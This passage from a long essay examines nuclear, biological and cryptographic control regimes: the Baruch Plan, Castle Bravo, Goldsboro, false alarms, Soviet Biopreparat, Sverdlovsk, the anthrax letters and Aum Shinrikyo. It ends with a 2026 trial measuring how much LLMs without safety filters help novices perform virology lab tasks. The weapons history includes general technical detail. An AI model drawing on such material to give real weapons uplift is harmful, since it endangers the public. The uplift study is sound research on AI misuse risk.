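Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past. Like the American plan, this one asked the other side to take the first risk, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

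On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. But the vote only approved a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

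### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, and that removing one would probably not have saved it. One reason was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

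Monitoring was another obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given foreigners wide access to the Soviet Union, which its leaders regarded as a mortal danger. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both governments. Agreement was especially difficult because only one side had the bomb, so every intermediate stage would have favoured one side or the other.

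Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's papers to show how carefully he managed the negotiations. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, and the next month Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway does not conclude from this that Stalin thought a deal possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

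Many American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to be its sole owners for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build one, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy kept American war planners from knowing how few bombs their own country had. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the Air Force had 196 bombs when the whole country had about seven.

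Baruch then spent much of his effort on a rule against vetoes that might have changed little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The episode is good evidence that rivals find it hard to move from one country's monopoly to a shared one, but it provides no evidence about how safely the authority would have run its plants.

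The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The blogger Signore Galilei concludes in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

### Castle Bravo

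The worst known misjudgement by the central US nuclear authority came on 1 March 1954, when it tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected about 6 megatons, but the explosion released 15, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

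The error concerned the fuel, lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the deuterium. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which yields tritium and leaves a neutron free to react again. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. The fission of that uranium produced much of the fallout.

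Commanders had also trusted their weather forecast. *The Bravo Accident* records their belief that fallout would take at least 12 to 15 hours to reach the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik and would have decayed to safe levels by then. Two hours before the test they judged that the forecast still held, but fallout arrived within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a US government history, counts about 665 overexposed islanders and calls Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. The military moved more than 230 people off three atolls, including 28 of its own personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Most of the other overexposed islanders lived on Ailuk, which officials decided not to evacuate.

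People from Rongelap suffered nausea, burning skin and, within weeks, lesions and hair loss. On 11 March the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that some people had unexpectedly received radiation during a "routine" test, that there were no burns and that everyone was well. Doctors treated the islanders under Project 4.1, which also used them to study the effects of fallout. According to the National Security Archive, the project's directive barred staff from discussing its purpose or findings with anyone who lacked a "need to know".

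The truth came out because fallout had also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard. It returned to port on 14 March, and a newspaper broke the story two days later. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that chemicals in the coral dust had caused the men's skin injuries, and that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September. The Americans had kept secret that much of the blast came from splitting ordinary uranium, but Japanese chemists found a sign of it, uranium-237, in the ash.

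The exclusion zone and the fallout forecast both relied on a single yield estimate, which was wrong because the calculation missed the reaction in lithium-7. A second team making its own estimate might have caught the mistake, or might have repeated it, since both teams would have worked from the same incomplete measurements.

### The Goldsboro bombs

Late on 23 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert developed a fuel leak, and just after midnight it broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each fell out. One was buried in a muddy field. The other came down by parachute and went through most of the steps of a real attack. The breakup pulled out its safety pins, its timers ran, its batteries charged, and its circuits sent a firing signal when it hit the ground.

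Officials told the public that the bombs were unarmed and could not have exploded. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said privately that only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the bombs' non-nuclear parts, reviewed the accident. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit could plausibly have closed it as the aircraft broke up. He judged that type of bomb not safe enough for airborne alert. The public learned of his finding in 2013, when the Guardian published his memo, which the journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

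The Defense Department later acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 2% chance of one, the formula for many holders, applied to accidents, would put the chance of at least one explosion at 48%. This is only an illustration, since some of the weapons lacked their nuclear cores, but it shows why the absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents is weak evidence that each was safe.

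In 1968 the Pentagon tightened its safety standard, requiring new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Sandia developed switches to meet the standard, but some older designs stayed in service into the 1980s.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

An early-warning system can also endanger people by giving a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from a simulated attack had reached the live displays.

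NORAD had been testing software on equipment connected to the warning network, assuming that test data would stay off the operational screens. The press reported the alarm almost at once, which prompted a worried letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In a memo made public decades later, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him. A Senate inquiry in 1980 found 147 false indications over 18 months that were serious enough to require an assessment of whether an attack was under way. By then a faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused two more alarms. NORAD later built a separate testing site.

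The Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had entered service only the year before. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. The Soviet government did not disclose the incident, and Petrov's former commander made it public in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

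The common claim that Petrov saved the world goes too far, because he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, during one of the tensest months of the Cold War. Petrov caught the 1983 error by disagreeing with his computer, whereas a second, independent source of information had exposed the error in 1979.

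### Perrow's dilemma

An officer who can disagree with a computer can also disagree with an order. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two features to explain why some organizations cannot escape this problem. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so fast that they leave little time or slack for recovery.

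| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly lines: either kind of control works | Dams: central control works best |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local discretion works best | Nuclear plants and weapons: both are necessary, and they conflict |

Complex systems need local discretion, because only the people on the spot can work out what is going wrong, and they need freedom to try things. Tightly coupled systems need central command, because there is no time for discussion and everyone has to follow a plan prepared in advance. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs operators who obey instantly and also think for themselves. Perrow doubted that any organization could manage this for long. He expected such systems to have occasional accidents however hard people tried, and wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear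 power.

Commanders of American nuclear forces want weapons that always work when the president gives the order and never work otherwise, but these goals have repeatedly conflicted. If only the president could release the weapons, one bomb on Washington could disable the whole arsenal. President Eisenhower therefore authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. President Kennedy tightened control by ordering coded locks for weapons in Europe. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

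### Sagan's test and the high-reliability reply

Perrow's opponents were researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They credited this record to backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. They also thought these organizations had found a way around Perrow's dilemma. A carrier is strictly hierarchical in routine work, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing. Shared training lets local decisions match what those at the centre would have wanted.

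In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a hard case for Perrow, since no American weapon had exploded by accident. In the records, he should find safeguards that worked as designed if the optimists were right, and hidden near-misses that nobody had planned for if Perrow was right.

Sagan found many near-misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order to take off, and pilots in nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway until an officer stopped them. The next day, a California base launched a scheduled test missile while crews there were preparing other missiles for war. Soviet observers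 could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

Sagan's best evidence concerned backup systems, which the Berkeley researchers had counted as a strength. The Air Force worried that if its warning radar at Thule in Greenland went silent, it might not know whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown, so it kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling overhead to look. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, scattering plutonium. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack, so the backup had created a new way for a war to start.

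Sagan also found that people hid mistakes to protect themselves and their units, which left their superiors with too little information to learn from. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, although no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had described how some organizations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that good management guarantees it. He saw the two approaches as complementary.

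That fact is weak evidence for either side. If the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 81 years would still be 44%. The record is hard to reconcile only with a yearly risk above about 3.6%, and nobody would accept a risk close to that. The near-misses add evidence, but which side they support depends on why the last barrier held. If it held because engineers had provided several independent barriers, the Berkeley researchers have the better case. At Goldsboro, the breakup of one aircraft caused most of the barriers to fail together, which favours Sagan.

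### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Despite these failures, limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons has been a large success. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned to Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that might fight each other, compared with 300 pairs if there were 25 such states. No group outside a government is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon.

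Governments achieved this without the monopoly that Baruch wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agree not to build any, accept IAEA inspections and may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) attributes the strength of the arrangement to its combination of binding commitments and independent verification. Control is only partly centralized, because governments own the plants and the weapons while a single agency inspects the civilian plants.

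Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a lawful plant serves an unlawful purpose, a job that Barnard and colleagues thought impossible. They audit nuclear material much as accountants audit money, and aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The results have been mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and its full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, now in force in about 140 countries, that lets inspectors visit undeclared places.

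The agency has also detected cheating that nobody could stop. In 1992 its chemists showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Baruch had foreseen that detection would achieve little if the great powers could not agree on a penalty. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran then held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and after the attacks its inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

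It is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the treaty. The United States protects dozens of allies that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. Some countries, such as Sweden, decided that a bomb would cost too much and make them a target. Terrorists face a more basic obstacle, which is that bomb material is difficult to make, and inspections and guarded stockpiles help keep it out of their hands. The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to expect similar success with weapons that need no rare material.

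### After New START

The treaty has done much less to restrain the governments that already had weapons. The world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. On-site inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

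China, which has never accepted limits on its arsenal, had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The major powers have refrained from nuclear test explosions since the 1990s, but the treaty that would ban them has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

New START's inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Satellite images show silos and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Without these inspections, each government now has to estimate the other's arsenal largely from its own intelligence, and faces the same temptation to assume the worst that Barnard and colleagues described in 1946.

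## Biological weapons: what states, an insider and a sect did

Governments have so far made nearly all known biological weapons, although germs look like the weapon that small groups could most easily make and the one that most needs strong central control. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms of plutonium, but nobody can audit germs that way, because they multiply and a vaccine plant uses much the same skills and equipment as a weapons plant. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War and killed thousands of people. The United States had a biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and Iraq had one before the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet Union had the largest programme.

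### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the first to sign, while it was starting a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists notice of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The programme dated from the 1920s and continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s.

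Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in 1973 as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. It had some forty research and production sites, including a dozen major complexes, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*, and its staff divided their effort about evenly between new weapons and cures. The cover worked well because the medical work was real. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had predicted this kind of suspicion in 1946.

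Outsiders learned the full extent of the programme only after two of its scientists defected, as Chas (2022) recounts. Vladimir Pasechnik went to Britain in 1989, and Alibekov reached the United States in 1992. Between the defections, in May 1990, the British and American governments formally accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Biopreparat helped to write the Soviet denial. By Alibekov's account, he delivered the draft to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true.

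### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The clearest sign of the programme had come eleven years earlier. In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it by eating infected meat or, far more dangerously, by breathing in the spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

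Some people in Sverdlovsk never believed the official story. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher there, told reporters decades later that he had known at once the disease was not coming from food, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. But the KGB had seized the hospital records, and specialists abroad had to judge the story from what Soviet officials chose to show them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found the official story plausible in the 1980s.

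Meselson changed his mind after he took a team to the city in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews and records to map where the victims had lived and spent their days. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that a northerly wind had blown along that line shortly before people began to fall ill, so the team dated the release to 2 April.

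Bad meat could not easily explain this pattern. Shops and black-market traders would have spread it around a city of more than a million people, and families who ate together would have fallen ill together. Even if one resident in ten had lived or worked inside the strip, only about seven of 66 victims should have been there if meat was the cause, but most were. Bad meat would also not have killed animals many miles downwind.

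The map shows where the spores came from but not why they escaped. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The filter story is second-hand, and Western inspectors had still not seen the site when Frontline reported it. Alibekov's death estimate is probably much too high, since only a small fraction of the people in the plume's path fell ill. President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it.

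### Why the treaty did not catch it

Under the convention, a laboratory's legality depends on its purpose. Countries may keep any germ in the quantities that medical, protective or other peaceful work justifies, so the existence of a plant is not in itself a "red light", as it would have been under the 1946 atomic plan. The treaty created no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the United States asked about the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980, Moscow repeated its claim that contaminated meat was the cause, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

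It is uncertain whether inspectors would have found the programme. After Pasechnik defected, British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991. They left convinced that the Soviet Union was hiding weapons work, but they had no proof. Alibekov was one of the officials who had been hiding it. UN inspectors did better in Iraq, where the government had lost a war and had to let them in. They traced purchases of supplies that Iraq's hospitals could not have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors in Iraq did better mostly because they were allowed to do more, and few governments would accept those terms in peacetime.

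Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the treaty's meetings since 2006, defends the convention despite these gaps. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he grants that it lacks formal verification but points out that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed, because generals also had reasons to dislike weapons that act slowly and can blow back on their own troops.

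### The talks in 2026

Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating a binding protocol that would have added inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it.

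The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. When its ninth session ended in August 2026, officials calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. The talks were further from verification than that figure suggests. Delegates were still arguing over whether any arrangements could be legally binding, a phrase the United States had questioned, and on this subject the draft would mainly create another working group to continue the discussion. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that raised objections in recent sessions. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a full review of the treaty in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode without agreement.

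Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has called for a binding protocol with an effective way to check compliance and has accused other countries of suspicious military research abroad, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia and 17 other governments asked the UN secretary-general to review the rules, unchanged since 1990, for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The rules let the secretary-general send investigators without a Security Council vote. A revision could modernize them or give governments new ways to obstruct an investigation.

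### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died, two of them postal workers, and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, so publicly that the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Meanwhile, geneticists had found that the spores in the letters contained an unusual mixture of variants. Investigators collected more than a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain, found the full mixture in only eight, and traced all eight to a single flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its custodian was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine the letters. Ivins killed himself in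 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and named him as the only culprit.

No court ever tested that conclusion. In 2011 a US National Academies committee that the FBI had asked to review the science found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen separately in another laboratory's culture, and the FBI had not done enough to rule this out. More than a hundred people also had access to the flask or its contents. The FBI answered that it had other evidence too, such as Ivins's unexplained nights alone in the laboratory. The doubts are more about whether Ivins was responsible than about whether the spores came from a laboratory. The letters contained a strain that existed mainly in research laboratories, many of which had received it from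 Fort Detrick, so whoever posted them had probably either worked in such a laboratory or obtained the spores from someone who did.

The United States responded by building more laboratories. The number registered to handle dangerous germs at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. More than 10,000 people came to hold clearance to work with the most dangerous germs. Some of the new research was itself risky, including gain-of-function work, which alters germs to learn how they might become more dangerous.

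Congress also required background checks. If the number of cleared staff grew as fast as the number of laboratories, screening had to cut the average risk per person by about 70% just to keep the total insider risk from rising. Screening can sometimes do that, because a few people account for most of the risk. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that Ivins's medical history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance.

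Accidents are harder to screen out. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out anthrax samples for more than a decade in the belief that they were dead, when some were alive. Nearly 200 laboratories had received the samples. Nobody fell ill, but this was a clear case of correlated error, because one supplier's faulty procedure had put the same hazard in all of those laboratories at once.

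### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with germs

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to kill many people without state support. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

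Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a team that interviewed Asahara's former lieutenants, some of them on death row. The team published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Philipp Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the research, summarized them for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He writes that in 1990 the sect sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near targets including two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill and the police did not notice. In 1993 the sect released anthrax from the roof of one of its own buildings in a residential district, and later from a truck. No person is known to have been harmed, including the members who inhaled the anthrax.

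The sect probably never had a dangerous strain of either germ. Its cultures were contaminated, its sprayers worked badly, and its chief biologist had studied viruses, not bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary from the think tank that published the study, reports Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel learned in the laboratory, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect did have competent chemists. Its sarin, a nerve gas, killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and injured thousands.

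Aum's organization made the failures worse. The sect was highly centralized, with about a dozen leaders running the weapons programmes and sometimes driving the trucks. These leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he decided what to try next based on bad information. Sagan found much the same fault among American nuclear crews. Asahara eventually decided that the US government had exaggerated the threat of germ weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

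### The police and the four months before the subway attack

The Japanese police had plenty of warning about the sect. In 1989 a lawyer who represented members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son. Sect members had murdered all three. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell and the slime that fell around the sect's building, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In April 1994 a group of lawyers told the police that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. This was two months before the attack in Matsumoto. Detectives investigating that attack focused on an innocent local resident.

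Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau, published his own account in 2025. According to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of that book, the agency's laboratory confirmed on 16 November 1994 that soil from near a sect compound contained traces of sarin. The police planned to raid the compound on 22 March 1995, but the sect attacked the subway on 20 March, 124 days after the laboratory result.

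Much of the delay came from the division of Japan's police by prefecture. Only three prefectural forces had cases against the sect, and the agency wanted to use Tokyo's much larger force, which had no jurisdiction until sect members kidnapped a man in the capital in February 1995. Officials also feared for the officers who would enter a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the military. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that he had not expected an attack. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, told Vice that the post-war police also did not want people to accuse them of using force against religious groups, as the state's security forces had done before 1945.

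The restraint that Reader describes protected the sect as well as many harmless religions. A police force with national jurisdiction could probably have acted sooner, and in 1996 parliament changed the law to let prefectural forces operate outside their own borders in such cases. But a national force would not have solved everything. Central officials already had the laboratory result in November and still hesitated, and the sect had at least six followers inside the Tokyo police, who may have warned it of the raid.

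The police needed only to test the samples they already held and act on the result, which would not have required anything like Bostrom's worldwide surveillance. Ordinary police work had accidentally halted the sect's weapons work before. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the sect dismantled its weapons plants, and it did not restart its germ programme until 1992. The Danzig study called the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but found that the few police actions set the weapons work back badly.

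### What the comparison supports

Governments have been the larger source of danger from biological weapons so far. The Soviet accident killed at least 66 people and the anthrax letters five, while Aum's germs killed nobody. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing none. This is the only large biological attack by a group without state help that is known to have worked. These counts include only known cases, and a secret programme or a failed plot may leave no trace. Even so, a hidden private effort as large as Biopreparat is hard to imagine.

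The cases also show that the ability to make such weapons and the wish to use them have rarely occurred together. The Soviet Union had an enormous capacity to make them but, as far as historians know, never used them in a war. Aum badly wanted to use its biological weapons but could not make them work. If the FBI is right, the anthrax letters killed people because one man had both the wish to use such a weapon and access to a government laboratory. The staff and stocks of state programmes are therefore a danger to everyone, even after a programme closes. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, analysts still worry that other countries could recruit former Soviet weapons scientists and that Russia's scattered germ collections may not be secure.

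Aum's failure tells us much less about the next group. Bleek thinks that if the sect had solved one problem, several others would still have stopped it, but also that it failed as much through its own bungling as because the task was difficult. In the years after the Tokyo attack, senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back about 25 years later and found these predictions too gloomy. But going thirty-one years without a mass-casualty germ attack by terrorists more or less rules out only a yearly risk above 9%. If the risk were 2% a year, a run that long would happen more than half the time. Those years also don't show what a group could do with better tools.

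### A trial of novices with AI

AI systems that answer expert questions about biology are the most obvious of these better tools. If they can supply the hands-on knowledge that Aum's biologists lacked, the sect's failure is no longer very reassuring. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, eight weeks to teach themselves five laboratory tasks. Together the tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

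Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI seemed to raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

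The trial probably understates the danger from people who already know some biology. They can discard a model's wrong answers and use the rest, whereas a novice often cannot tell which answers are wrong. Aum's chief biologist had begun a doctorate and had years to work, while the trial's participants had eight weeks. AI companies have also released much stronger models since the trial ended in August 2025. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the steps as separate exercises. A real group would have to join the steps together and obtain everything itself, in some cases from companies that check who is ordering DNA and what it is for.

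## Cryptography: government control from the 1970s to the AI discoveries of 2026

A cipher is mathematics that anyone can copy, whereas making a nuclear bomb takes rare metal and growing a deadly germ takes laboratory skill. The United States nonetheless classed most encryption products as munitions until 1996, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporting them required a licence.

The policy grew out of the Second World War, when British and American codebreakers read German and Japanese messages and learned where submarines and fleets were heading. Both governments wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. In the United States this became the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which also protects the government's own communications. The two jobs conflict whenever the public gets a strong cipher, because the same cipher can protect an American bank and a foreign army. Police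 later worried that kidnappers and terrorists could use encryption to talk without being overheard.

Encryption harms people only by hiding what someone else is doing. It favours defence, meaning it makes protection cheaper or easier relative to attack, so limiting it usually leaves ordinary users less safe.

### Secrecy orders and a voluntary review

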